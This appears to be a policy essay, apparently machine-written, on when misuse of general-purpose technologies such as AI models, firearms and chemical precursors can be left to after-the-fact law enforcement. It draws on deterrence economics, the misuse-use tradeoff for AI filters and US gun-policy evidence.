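# When Misuse of General-Purpose Technology Can Be Left to After-the-Fact Law Enforcement

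## How punishment after the fact works, and six conditions that weaken it

A general-purpose technology is a product or technique that has many lawful uses but can also be used to cause harm. (Economists use the term more narrowly, for inventions such as electricity that change a whole economy.) Examples include firearms, industrial chemicals, encryption software, online platforms and AI models. Misuse means intentionally using such a technology to cause harm, which excludes accidental factory explosions and software faults, however severe. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines the misuse of AI in the same way. It acknowledges that "harmful" is a political word and considers only cases that large parts of society would recognise as harm.

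Governments can deal with misuse in two broad ways. In after-the-fact (*ex post*) enforcement, police and courts investigate, prosecute, punish or award damages once somebody has committed or attempted a harmful act. Advance (*ex ante*) control applies before any harm occurs, through measures such as licences, checks on buyers, limits on sales, blocks built into the product or restrictions on its release.

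For most goods, the state acts only after someone misuses them. Almost any adult can buy a kitchen knife, and the police pursue only those who stab someone. This leaves lawful users alone, which is the main advantage. But it works only if potential offenders expect to be caught and fear the punishment, and some victims will be harmed before the state acts.

### The ground between waiting and preventing

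Many laws don't fit neatly into either description. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has worked out much of the theory of how to choose between them. His *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) distinguishes three points at which the law can intervene: before an act, after the act but before any harm, and after the harm. A fence round a reservoir keeps a polluter from reaching the water. A fine for running a hotel without sprinklers punishes an act, whether or not a fire breaks out. A court award to an injured neighbour comes only after the injury.

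Criminal law works at all three moments. A police officer can take a gun from someone about to fire it, a prosecutor can charge a person who fired and missed, and a murderer can expect a heavier sentence than someone who tried and failed. Attempt offences therefore lie somewhere in the middle of the range. So do conspiracy offences, which make it a crime to agree with others to commit a crime, though in many places only after a member of the group has taken some step towards it. Both kinds of offence punish something that has already happened, but they can still prevent harm to the victim if someone notices the preparations in time.

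Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, defends punishing attempts that hurt nobody on the grounds that it raises the penalty an offender can expect, since a person planning a crime does not know whether it will succeed. A numerical example in Shavell's later chapter shows the size of the effect when the penalty is money. Suppose an act gains a person 50 and has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society would be better off without the act. If the court waits for harm, the person pays only one time in ten, so the threat outweighs the gain only for someone who owns more than 500. If the court instead charges 100 every time for the act itself, the threat outweighs the gain for anyone who owns more than 50.

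Serial numbers and sales records are closer to control in advance, because makers and dealers have to comply before anything goes wrong. But a serial number doesn't stop anyone from buying or firing a gun. It is useful almost entirely in later investigations, where it helps with attribution, which means establishing who committed an act well enough to arrest, sue or sanction them. Anderljung and Hazell describe an equivalent for AI, in which a company can trace a piece of generated text back to its source when the police bring a warrant. This makes punishment more likely without refusing anyone service. The drawback is that the company keeps records about customers who have done nothing wrong, which is easy to forget because customers don't notice it.

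### Becker's condition, and a police force with 500 cases

Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. His essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort elsewhere. The theory explains crime by differences in people's costs and benefits, without assuming that criminals have a special psychology.

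For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the theory reduces to a comparison of three numbers. Let *p* be the chance of punishment, *S* the penalty in money terms and *g* the gain from the offence. The threat deters the offender when

*p* × *S* > *g*

A thief who stands to gain 1,000 and sees a one-in-ten chance of a 50,000 penalty faces an expected penalty of 5,000, and so decides not to steal. Becker measures a prison sentence in money too, by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value the prisoner places on lost freedom, so *S* can stand for a sentence as well as a fine.

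Legislators can set *S* by passing a law. They have much less control over *p*, which depends on how many offences people commit and how many the police can handle. Becker defines *p* as the share of offences that end in a conviction, so if a police force can produce only so many convictions a year, each additional offence lowers the chance of punishment for all the others.

Suppose a police force can investigate *K* = 500 cases a year and identifies the offender in *a* = 60% of them, so it can punish 300 offences a year. An offender gains 1,000 from an offence and loses 50,000 if punished. If there are *N* offences a year, and *N* is at least 500, the chance that an offence is punished is *p* = *aK*/*N*.

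| Offences a year (*N*) | Chance of punishment (*p*) | Expected penalty (*p* × *S*) | Gain (*g*) | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 15,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 15,000 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 1,000 | On the edge |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 150 | 1,000 | No |

When the number of offences rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the offence becomes worth the risk, even though the law is the same and the police have lost no officers. A new technology can cause this just by making the offence quicker and cheaper to commit. More people can then commit it, and each gains more because their costs are lower.

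At 100,000 offences, deterrence is hard to restore by improving any one factor. Perfect attribution, with *a* at 100%, would raise the expected penalty from 150 to 250, still only a quarter of the gain. Restoring deterrence through police work alone would require investigating more than 3,300 cases a year instead of 500, and doing it through severity alone would require a penalty above 333,000. Once offences pass 15,000, the gain exceeds the expected penalty, so more people offend and *p* falls further. A crime wave that began for an unrelated reason could therefore, in principle, sustain itself.

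In practice, deterrence is more robust than this example suggests in some respects. Offenders differ in what they gain and what they fear, so deterrence weakens gradually rather than vanishing at a threshold, as it does in the example. Many people would not commit the offence however much they stood to gain, and Becker's equation has a term for such influences, including a person's willingness to break the law. Police also give priority to serious cases, assigning detectives to a murder but only filing a report of a stolen bicycle, so *p* can stay high for grave offences while it collapses for petty ones. The example best fits petty offences, where no single loss justifies an investigation although the total may be very large.

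One person may also commit many offences. If 1,000 people commit those 100,000 offences, 100 each, the police can investigate half of the offenders and punish 300, which raises each offender's chance of punishment back to 0.3. Each still gains 100,000 a year against an expected penalty of 15,000, so the threat of punishment fails to deter them unless sentences grow with the number of victims. Imprisoning those 300 would still prevent the 30,000 offences a year that they would otherwise commit.

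The evidence Becker had on offenders' behaviour came from studies of seven felonies across American states, including robbery, burglary and car theft. These studies usually found that a change in *p*, the probability of conviction, had a larger effect than a proportionally equal change in *S*, the punishment. In his framework, that means offenders like risk, at least in the range the studies covered. Legislatures are still tempted to raise *S*, because a longer sentence costs nothing until a judge imposes it. If offenders were neutral about risk, halving *p* and doubling *S* would deter them equally well, since the expected penalty would be the same, and would save money on police and courts. Becker suggests that this explains the severe punishments of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries in countries where the chance of capture was low.

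Those findings date from the 1960s and concern ordinary street crime, so they are weak evidence for claims about, for example, hackers. But they do suggest that a state that lets *p* fall cannot count on harsher sentences to restore deterrence. Keeping *p* high also costs money. In 1965, American public spending on those seven felonies averaged about $500 per reported offence and about $2,000 per arrest.

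### Lawsuits, regulation and people who cannot pay

Victims can also sue, and the theory of when lawsuits suffice is better developed than the theory of when criminal punishment does. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether to leave a risk to liability or regulate it beforehand. The first is who understands the risk better. It makes sense to let the people running a risk choose their own precautions and pay for any harm when they understand it better than any public authority, but a rule is better when the authority knows more. The second is whether they could pay in full for the harm they might do. The third is the chance that they would escape a suit, perhaps because nobody can trace the harm to its source. The fourth is administrative cost, which often favours liability because courts have to act only when something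 has gone wrong, while inspectors have to visit everybody.

Economists call people judgment-proof if they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. That person would lose $30,000 whether the liability was $30,000 or $100,000, so the extra $70,000 doesn't make them more careful. The same applies to a power company worth $100 million that is considering building a reactor that could cause billions in losses. Insurance is a poor remedy, because 70% of the premium for full cover in the $30,000 case would pay for losses the buyer would not otherwise have to bear.

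Escaping a suit and being unable to pay weaken deterrence in different ways, though many economists long treated them as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate them in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. The chance of escaping a suit reduces expected damages proportionally, so a one-in-four chance of being sued turns damages of 100,000 into an expected 25,000. Lack of money instead caps the damages a defendant can pay. A court can offset the one-in-four chance by quadrupling the damages, but raising them above the cap adds no deterrence. In the policing example, restoring deterrence at 100,000 offences called for a penalty above 333,000. Few petty offenders have that much to lose, which leaves prison as the only further penalty once they reach the cap.

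Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts these elements together. Each party can spend an amount *x* on care, which lowers the chance of an accident, written here as *r*(*x*). The harm from an accident, *h*, differs from party to party. Society would like each party to minimise the cost of care plus expected harm:

*x* + *r*(*x*) × *h*

Under liability a party minimises something smaller, because the victim sues only with probability *q* and can collect no more than the party's assets, *y*:

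*x* + *r*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

If the harm is 100,000, the party has assets of 30,000 and the chance of a suit is 50%, the party behaves as though an accident would cause 15,000 in damage. Regulation has a different defect, which is that the regulator cannot see each party's *h* and has to set one standard for everybody, based on the average. Safe parties then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little.

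Using liability and regulation together is generally best. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of liability will lead the more dangerous parties to take more care than the standard requires. Liability alone produces the ideal outcome if every victim sues and every party can pay, so a standard adds nothing in that case. But if the chance of a suit or the parties' assets are low enough, liability leads nobody to exceed the standard, and only regulation affects how much care they take.

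### Intended harm

Shavell's model of liability and regulation is about accidents, so its conclusions need some care when applied to deliberate harm. Several of the model's terms change when the person responsible wants someone to get hurt, as a poisoner does and a careless driver does not.

First, deliberate harm calls for a different aim than accidents do. In the economics of accidents, some harm is worth accepting because driving and manufacturing are useful and perfect safety would be too expensive. Formally the same holds for crime, since both Becker and Shavell count the offender's gain as part of social welfare, but hardly anyone outside economics would count a poisoner's satisfaction as a benefit. For deliberate harm, the sensible aim is to reduce it as far as society can while keeping the burden on everyone else, mainly lawful users, tolerable.

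Deliberate offenders also make themselves harder to catch and punish, which lowers *p*. Unlike a power company that has had an accident, a fraudster can plan to disappear before committing the fraud, use other people's accounts, and may choose to live in a country that will not hand over suspects. Some offenders want something that can't be measured in money, and no penalty can deter a person who expects to die in the attack. Prison lets the state deter people who have no money and keeps them from offending again, which is why Shavell has the state use it once fines have exhausted an offender's wealth. But the penalty is still capped at a life sentence, though this cap is higher than the one set by an offender's wealth.

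The argument from knowledge has two parts, and only the second applies to deliberate attacks. The first is that a party's private knowledge benefits society, because a party who expects to pay for harm will use that knowledge to prevent it. This holds in the accident model, but an attacker's private knowledge helps only the attacker. The second is that the state doesn't know which buyer is dangerous. Shavell applies this to guns: if the authorities cannot tell who will draw a weapon and threaten someone, it may be better to punish the threat than to ban carrying guns altogether. A rule imposed early applies to everybody in the category, so the worse the state is at identifying offenders, the more of the burden falls on innocent people.

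Finally, a safety standard works only if someone will comply with it. A hotel chain fits sprinklers because it has premises, licences and a reputation to protect, but nobody planning a crime observes a standard of care. Advance control of deliberate harm therefore has to bind the shop, platform, laboratory or software company through which the offender must pass. These parties also have money, so a victim who cannot collect from the offender has a reason to sue them. The theorem covers only accidents, but its case for combining advance control with punishment after the fact reasonably extends to deliberate harm, since a shop can apply a lighter check where the police solve most of the cases that slip past it.

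### The misuse chain and the misuse-use tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell ask where along that path a control should go. Their misuse chain has three stages. An actor first needs the capabilities to do harm, from AI and elsewhere. The misuse then causes harm, for instance when a fake image reaches an audience. Afterwards, somebody responds to the harm. A government or company can restrict the capability at the first stage, reduce the damage at the second, and punish the actor and repair the harm at the third.

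The last stage can include new safeguards as well as prison. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student told them what he had done. Partly in response, the US government's portal for public comments added tests to screen out automated submissions. A rule about what happens after a crime can also help prevent it. American law lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges above $50, so financial institutions bear most of the loss and have a good reason to invest in security.

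Anderljung and Hazell prefer intervening at the later stages where that is enough, because whoever intervenes can then see what the user did with the technology instead of having to guess. When a user asks how best to break into a given network, for example, the AI company often cannot tell whether the user is a thief or works for a security firm hired by the network's owner. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, their shorter summary of the argument, adds that controls near the start of the chain can rule out entire classes of use. A ban on any text about violence, for instance, would stop a model from discussing many novels. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for people who write or apply AI law, lists seven factors that should shape an intervention, including how blunt it is and the balance between certain and severe penalties.

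Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting capabilities is worthwhile when measures at the later stages don't work well enough, when the harm is large, or when a restriction would mostly spare lawful users. They consider the design of poisons a strong case. In 2021, two researchers changed a drug-discovery program to reward toxicity, and within hours it had generated more than 40,000 candidate toxins on an ordinary laptop. Defending a population against a novel poison is very hard, and ideally the law would punish the poisoner at the planning stage. If people had to use the model through the developer's servers, the developer could filter toxic outputs and log each user's requests. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that anyone who can train a similar model could avoid both measures, but they still see value in reducing the number of people able to design poisons.

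To compare the harm a control prevents with the lawful use it blocks, they propose a formula:

misuse-use tradeoff = value ratio × targetedness ratio

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly flagged) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a flagged use)

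Multiplied out, this is the total harm a control prevents divided by the total lawful value it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the control, before counting the cost of running it. One sentence in the 2023 paper defines targetedness as the inverse, with the loss of use in the numerator, but a higher score means a better control only under the definition in the equation. A later journal version, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), keeps the tradeoff central to its argument and adds the screening of DNA orders as an example of a control outside AI.

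People tend to overlook the share of uses that are misuses, but this term can outweigh all the others. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 requests to an AI service is malicious, and that an excellent filter catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are malicious, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags 99,999 of the 9,999,900 lawful requests, which is about 1,000 false alarms for each true one.

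Whether that is intolerable depends on the remaining terms. If a wrongful refusal inconveniences a lawful user by the equivalent of one dollar, and a correct refusal stops a criminal, the filter breaks even when the average misuse would have done about $1,010 of damage. The filter is easily justified for requests for help with a nerve agent, but almost certainly not for requests for insulting pictures. The consequences of a flag matter just as much, because mistakenly sending the police to a thousand people would be a scandal, whereas mistakenly refusing their requests is a nuisance.

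Companies can improve these odds by looking at a user's behaviour over many outputs before cutting off access, as Anderljung and Hazell suggest. If a company acted only when two checks both raised a flag, and their errors were independent, it would catch 98 of the 100 malicious requests and wrongly flag about 1,000 lawful ones, or roughly ten for each true alarm. In practice the errors will rarely be independent, because a toxicologist or a security tester trips both checks for the same innocent reason. Measures that only make an output traceable avoid much of this problem because they have little effect on lawful use. The denominator of the ratio therefore stays small even when the measure applies to everyone.

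Lawful users can also benefit from a control. The 2023 paper cites an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in blocking it. Email would be worth much less to everybody without those filters, and counting only the wrongly blocked messages would leave out this benefit.

### The six conditions

Whether waiting is safe often depends on time, which neither Becker's condition nor the tradeoff formula includes. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes an adaptation buffer, the limited period between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced AI models and its spread to everyone else. During that period, society knows roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can strengthen its defences. Leaving a misuse to the police is easier when the buffer is long and society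 uses it to prepare.

This, the arithmetic of punishment, and the cost of controls together give six conditions. The more of them a misuse meets, the weaker the case for relying on punishment alone.

1. The harm is severe or irreversible, such as a death or the permanent spread of a file, so that no penalty, payment or repair can undo it. Irreversibility can also count against a control, because a hasty rule may be hard to repeal once agencies and databases have grown up around it.

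2. Attribution usually fails. Investigators cannot establish who committed the act well enough to arrest, sue or sanction anyone, and the size of the penalty then hardly matters.

3. Offences far outnumber the cases that police can investigate. The chance of punishment then falls towards zero even if each individual case would be easy to solve.

4. The likely offenders do not respond to the threat, because they expect to die, live beyond the reach of the courts, have nothing left to lose or want the harm more than they fear any sentence.

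5. There is too little time to respond. The harm is complete, or the capability has spread, before police can intervene or defenders can adapt.

6. A control point exists, meaning a place in the chain from tool to harm where a few identifiable parties can check, refuse or record a transaction, and using it costs lawful users an acceptable amount. Where there is no such place, even weak punishment may be the best policy available.

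## Firearms: buyer checks, serial numbers and home-made guns

American law deals with gun crime mainly by punishing it. Prosecutors charge people who shoot somebody, but they also charge people who possess a gun illegally, such as anyone with a felony conviction, so the police can sometimes step in before a shot is fired. The law also imposes two earlier controls. Federally licensed dealers must run a background check on each buyer, using government records of people barred from owning guns. Licensed makers and importers must put a serial number on every gun so that the police can later trace its first buyer.

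Licensed dealers are the control point. RAND's *How Gun Policies Affect Gun Industry Outcomes* counts 128,690 active federal licences in 2024, of which dealers and pawnbrokers held about 42%, or some 54,000. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that issues the licences, estimates that buyers acquired at least 15 million guns in 2023 in sales that involved a check.

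Very few of those buyers will ever shoot anyone. Assailants shot about 75,000 people in 2024, and even if each victim had been shot with a different, newly bought gun, that would be roughly one victim for every 200 guns sold. A check designed to predict which buyers would turn violent would mostly flag innocent people, as the AI filter did in the earlier example. The law requires only a check of whether the buyer is already barred.

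This system has a large gap because federal law doesn't require private sellers to check buyers, as the gun-control group Giffords points out. Someone who fails the check in a shop can try a private seller instead, unless the state has closed that route.

### Tracing a gun

To trace a pistol found after a shooting, the police send its make, model, calibre and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center. The centre asks the manufacturer, or the importer if the gun came from abroad, which wholesaler received it. The wholesaler names the shop, which looks up the form the buyer filled in and gives the centre the buyer's name. If the shop has gone out of business, the centre searches the records its owner had to hand over. Staff have to contact one company at a time because federal law forbids a central register of gun owners.

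A successful trace gives police the name of the gun's first retail buyer, who may never have met the shooter. *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* reports that ATF identified a buyer in 77% of the traces police requested between 2017 and 2021, which covered more than 1.9 million guns. For pistols, the median time between that first sale and the gun's recovery was 1,089 days, about three years, which is long enough for an owner to sell, lend or lose the gun. Americans also reported more than a million guns stolen in those five years, over 95% of them from private citizens.

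So a trace is often more useful against suppliers than against shooters. If police find a gun at a crime scene a few weeks after its sale, in the hands of someone other than the buyer, they may suspect a straw purchase, in which one person buys a gun for another who could not pass the check. When several such guns have the same first buyer, police can build a case against a trafficker. ATF warns against reading too much into trace figures, because police don't trace every crime gun, some of the guns they trace played no part in a crime, and the traced guns are not a random sample. The 77% is therefore the success rate for trace requests, and the equivalent rate for all guns used in crime is unknown.

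### How often the police catch the shooter

Most people who shoot someone in the United States are not punished for that shooting. *Unsolved Shootings* (Cook, 2026), a review by a Duke University economist who has studied gun crime for decades, estimates that 75,000 people were shot in 2024, of whom 15,000 died. The police arrested nobody in almost two-thirds of the shootings. In the national data, which miss some cases, they made an arrest in 46.5% of fatal shootings and 31% of non-fatal ones.

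The more familiar clearance rate for all homicides, about 60% in 2024, slightly overstates how often gun killings lead to an arrest. It includes killings without guns, and about one clearance in ten is "exceptional", meaning that the police believe they know the killer but made no arrest, perhaps because the suspect had died.

An arrest also doesn't always lead to punishment. Cook and a colleague followed more than 1,000 shootings in Durham, North Carolina. Between 2017 and 2021, 46% of the city's gun homicides led to an arrest and 42% to a prosecution. The figures for non-fatal shootings were 16% and 11%. Not every prosecution ends in a conviction, so Becker's *p*, the chance of punishment, was at most about one in nine for someone in Durham who shot and wounded another person.

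Arrest rates can move in the opposite direction from *p*. American police cleared more than 90% of homicides in the early 1960s and only about 60% by the 1990s, but the share of homicides that ended in a conviction rose over the same period. Cook and the criminologist Ashley Mancik suspect that the police had been casual about whom they arrested, especially when the victim was Black, and later waited until they had a case that would stand up in court. If so, the old 90% included many arrests that were never going to lead to punishment, some of them presumably of the wrong person.

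Cook says that people often doubt such an uncertain threat deters anyone, but cites studies of police operations against violent gangs in which even persistent offenders held back once the threat of prosecution became credible. Prison also keeps a shooter from shooting again, and a felony conviction bars him from buying a gun afterwards. But there is no good large-scale estimate of how many shootings imprisonment prevents.

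### The case for more detectives

If so few shooters face punishment, one response is to restrict guns and another is to catch more shooters. The best evidence for the second comes from comparing murders with shootings that the victim survives. In 1972 the law professor Franklin Zimring showed that the two kinds of case involve similar circumstances, motives and people. Whether the victim lives is largely luck, but a city's police will work far harder on the case if the victim dies, so the comparison is a reasonable test of what detective work achieves.

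In *Why Do Gun Murders Have a Higher Clearance Rate Than Gunshot Assaults?*, Cook, Braga and colleagues (2019) compared the two crimes in Boston. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning it compared existing groups of cases instead of assigning cases to detectives at random. Police cleared 43% of gun murders and 19% of non-fatal gun assaults. The gap arose mainly because detectives kept working on the murders after the first two days, which gave them time to persuade more witnesses to cooperate and to collect and analyse more forensic evidence.

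The comparison isn't perfect, because a surviving victim can refuse to talk. Many do, out of distrust of the police or fear of being called a snitch, and prosecutors are reluctant to take a case to trial without the victim's cooperation. Murder detectives don't have this problem, so extra effort alone might not raise the rate for non-fatal cases to 43%.

Boston had already raised its homicide clearance rate after adding detectives, training and oversight from 2011. Other cities have also had encouraging results. Denver created a unit to investigate non-fatal shootings as thoroughly as murders, and arrests rose in its first year. In Chicago, the police opened centres to help detectives with video and phone data, and the share of homicides leading to an arrest and prosecution rose from 18% in 2018 to 25% in 2020. Clearance rates elsewhere were falling at the time, but conditions were so unsettled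 that Cook, who led the evaluation, does not claim to have proved that the centres caused the increase.

Opponents of gun control therefore have a serious reply. Based on the 40,937 non-fatal cases in the 2024 data, police nationally would arrest someone in about 6,300 more shootings a year if they made arrests in non-fatal shootings as often as in fatal ones. People who commit fatal and non-fatal shootings are much alike, so each extra arrest should prevent about as much violence as an arrest for murder, and these arrests would not burden lawful gun owners. I would be surprised if any single new law on buyers did as much for shooting victims.

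Detectives are expensive, and many departments are still struggling to replace the officers who left during the pandemic. Even at the higher arrest rate, more than half of the shootings would end without an arrest. Policing also does nothing to prevent suicides, which make up more than half of American gun deaths, because the threat of punishment can't deter a person who intends to die. The law can prevent these deaths only if it acts before the person has a gun.

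### What the research finds about controls

RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy* is the fullest review of the evidence on gun laws. The fifth and last scheduled edition (RAND, 2026), published in January, draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. It rates the evidence for each effect of each type of law, from strongest to weakest, as "supportive", "moderate", "limited" or "inconclusive". According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funds the project, "supportive" requires significant effects in at least three studies, using at least two independent sets of data, with no significant evidence the other way. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) summarises the new ratings.

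| Control | What it appears to reduce | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Child-access laws | Gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among the young | Supportive |
| Waiting periods | Gun suicides; all homicides | Moderate |
| Waiting periods | All suicides; gun homicides | Limited |
| Background checks by dealers | Gun homicides | Moderate |
| Background checks on private sales | All homicides | Moderate |
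| Permits to purchase | Gun homicides; all homicides | Limited |

RAND's ratings describe how much good evidence there is that a law has an effect, so a law rated "limited" may still save more lives than one rated "moderate". This matters for permit laws, which require a buyer to pass a check and obtain a licence before going to the shop. The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, concludes that background checks alone have not been shown to reduce gun deaths substantially, and that they look more effective when combined with permits. RAND's ratings seem to place background checks above permits, but they compare the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect. RAND also says its confidence in permit laws has grown.

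Child-access laws have the best evidence, and they combine punishment with prevention. They let prosecutors charge an adult who leaves an unsecured gun within a child's reach. The threat of prison will not deter a suicidal fourteen-year-old, but it may well lead a careless parent to buy a lock. Threatening someone who controls access to a weapon can therefore be worthwhile even when the person who would do the harm can't be deterred.

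Waiting periods instead make a buyer wait some days before taking the gun home. Thirteen states and the District of Columbia have them for at least some guns. Hadah finds that they reduce gun suicides by 12%, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people, with no sign that people turn to other methods. Hadah also puts the deaths prevented at about 3,000 a year, which is roughly 0.92 per 100,000 across the whole American population. That figure is therefore better read as the effect of a national waiting period than of the existing state laws.

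A second analysis, described in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), used county death records from 1991 to 2019 and also found that waiting periods lower suicide rates. The effect was weaker in counties close to a state without a waiting period, presumably because people could buy a gun across the border. Both studies suggest that waiting periods save lives, and the delay is only a minor inconvenience for most buyers.

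### Objections to the evidence and to the laws

In *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, Murphy and Morral (2026), who work at RAND, explain why the effect of a gun law is hard to measure. There are only 50 states to compare, and homicides are rare enough that their numbers vary widely from year to year. States also tend to pass several gun laws close together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. With so little data, a study can easily miss a real effect. When it finds a significant one, it is likely to overstate the size and may even get the direction wrong. Since RAND's ratings depend on counting significant findings, the direction of a well-supported effect is more trustworthy than any particular percentage.

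The gun industry's trade association (NSSF, 2020) noted that RAND's 2020 edition downgraded the evidence that background checks reduce suicides, from "moderate" for gun suicides and "limited" for all suicides to "inconclusive" for both. The change weakens arguments that relied on the earlier ratings, but it also suggests that the reviewers were willing to downgrade a conclusion that gun-control groups liked.

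Writing for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, Williams attacks RAND's project in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report* because Arnold Ventures pays for it. Funding is a fair reason to look closely at a study, but Williams does not identify a mistake in any of the 207 studies or in how RAND rated them, so the objection is little reason to change the ratings.

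The objection about burdens on lawful users is stronger. In a study of waiting periods, Kopel, a lawyer and gun-rights scholar, concedes that a national waiting period would save at least one life somewhere. He argues that it might still make the country less safe by taking police away from other work and leaving law-abiding people unarmed when they need protection. For example, a woman whose former partner has threatened to kill her might reasonably want a gun without delay.

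Nobody knows how often that happens, because there is little research on defensive gun use. Napoletano lists it among the major gaps in RAND's review, along with hunting and recreation. RAND found no qualifying study showing that any of the 18 types of law harmed the gun industry, but it found no qualifying studies at all for eight of them. Researchers have spent three decades estimating the harm that gun laws prevent, but they have hardly begun to estimate the loss of lawful value, which also matters to the misuse-use tradeoff.

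Many gun owners would not treat the statistics as decisive. The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects a right to keep and bear arms. Since the Supreme Court's *Bruen* decision in 2022, a gun law has to be consistent with the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms, so a state cannot successfully defend a law in court just by showing that it prevents deaths.

### Home-made guns

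Background checks and serial numbers depend on a gun passing through a licensed business. A person who makes a gun at home, from a kit of parts or with a 3D printer, can avoid both. ATF calls such weapons privately made firearms, and the press calls them ghost guns. Most have no serial number, so the tracing centre has no chain of companies to follow. ATF identified the buyer in 77% of traces overall, but in only about 1% of traces of home-made guns.

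ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* counts 1,629 suspected home-made guns that police recovered and reported in 2017, and 27,490 in 2023. Part of the increase is real and part comes from police learning to recognise and report these weapons. These guns made up about 2% of all the guns that police submitted for tracing between 2017 and 2021.

People found with home-made guns are often young. Among possessors whose age ATF knew, 39% in 2022 and 2023 were under 25, and 6% were under 18, too young to buy any gun from a dealer. A home-made gun lets these people avoid the age limit as well as the background check.

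After-the-fact enforcement still works in some cases. In 2021, investigators in Wisconsin learned that a convicted felon was making guns in his basement and trading them for methamphetamine. They searched the house and found several 3D printers and a working plastic pistol that an airport metal detector failed to pick up. A federal court sentenced him to 46 months in prison. The police were able to find him without a serial number because he was selling to other people and word got out, but someone who makes one gun and tells nobody is much harder to catch.

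The federal government responded with a rule that took effect in August 2022. It made clear that some kits count as firearms, which brought their sellers back under existing gun-sale controls. These sellers need a licence, and they have to put serial numbers on the kits and check their buyers. The rule also requires licensed dealers to mark any home-made gun they take into stock.

Kit makers and gun owners challenged the rule in court, arguing that a box of unfinished parts is not a firearm under the Gun Control Act of 1968. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, decided in March 2025. Because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, the government needed to show only that it was valid for some products. The Court found that some kits are close enough to a finished pistol to count as firearms, but left open how the law applies to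 kits that need more work. It ruled only on the meaning of the statute and did not decide whether the Second Amendment protects making a gun at home.

It is hard to tell whether the rule has worked. Recoveries more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, then rose by only 1% between 2022 and 2023. The totals also include conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously, and recoveries of those rose from 2,924 to 5,816. Without them, ATF's figures show a fall of about 11%, from roughly 24,300 to 21,700. We would expect a fall if the rule had made kits harder to get, but gun violence in general also fell sharply from 2023, and several states had passed their own laws, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the rule.

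### Printers that refuse to make gun parts

Rules about kits do not cover people who print the parts from a file. In 2026 New York and California adopted laws requiring 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. This moves the point of control from gun shops to the few, easily identified companies that make printers and their software. It also burdens a much wider group, since most people who own a 3D printer have no interest in guns.

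A 3D printer works from a digital file that describes an object's shape. To block gun parts, software has to compare each file with a library of known gun designs before printing starts. The simplest method is to look for exact copies, which produces almost no false alarms but fails if someone makes a small change to the file. Software can instead look for similar shapes. This catches altered copies, but it also flags harmless objects, because many individual gun parts look like ordinary tubes, brackets and springs.

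Colour photocopiers that block the copying of banknotes are an encouraging but limited precedent. Central banks design their own notes and can print a pattern on them for the machines to detect. Gun designs carry no such pattern, and their designers would remove one if they could.

Lawful prints vastly outnumber gun parts, so even a low error rate would stop many hobbyists, schools and small engineering firms from making things they are entitled to make. A firm that loses a day's production has lost more than someone whose question a chatbot declines. Exempting industrial machines would spare some of these users, but anyone with access to a workshop could then still make gun parts. Checking designs would also reduce users' privacy if the printer has to send each one to a company's server.

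Critics also expect determined people to evade the block. Millions of older printers have no such software, and many owners build their own machines or replace the software that runs them. A trafficker who makes guns to sell has a strong motive to do the same. The block is more likely to stop an impulsive teenager with a new printer and a file from the internet, and the ages in ATF's data suggest that such people are a real part of the problem. Whether that justifies checking everyone else's designs depends mostly on the rate of false alarms. Legislators could require manufacturers to measure that rate before making the block compulsory.

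## Chemical precursors: sales limits, suspicious-purchase reports and substitution

Someone who makes a gun at home can avoid licensed dealers, but anyone who makes a bomb, a nerve agent or methamphetamine still has to obtain the ingredients, which regulators call precursors. Most precursors are ordinary commercial chemicals, and almost everyone who buys them has an innocent reason.

Chemicals can be controlled at the point of sale because somebody has to hand the product over or ship it. Ordinary customers also seldom need the stronger products, so a limit on concentration inconveniences few of them. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018) points out that printer ink, shampoo and nail polish remover contain explosives precursors at low concentrations, while factories use high concentrations to treat metal and make medicines.

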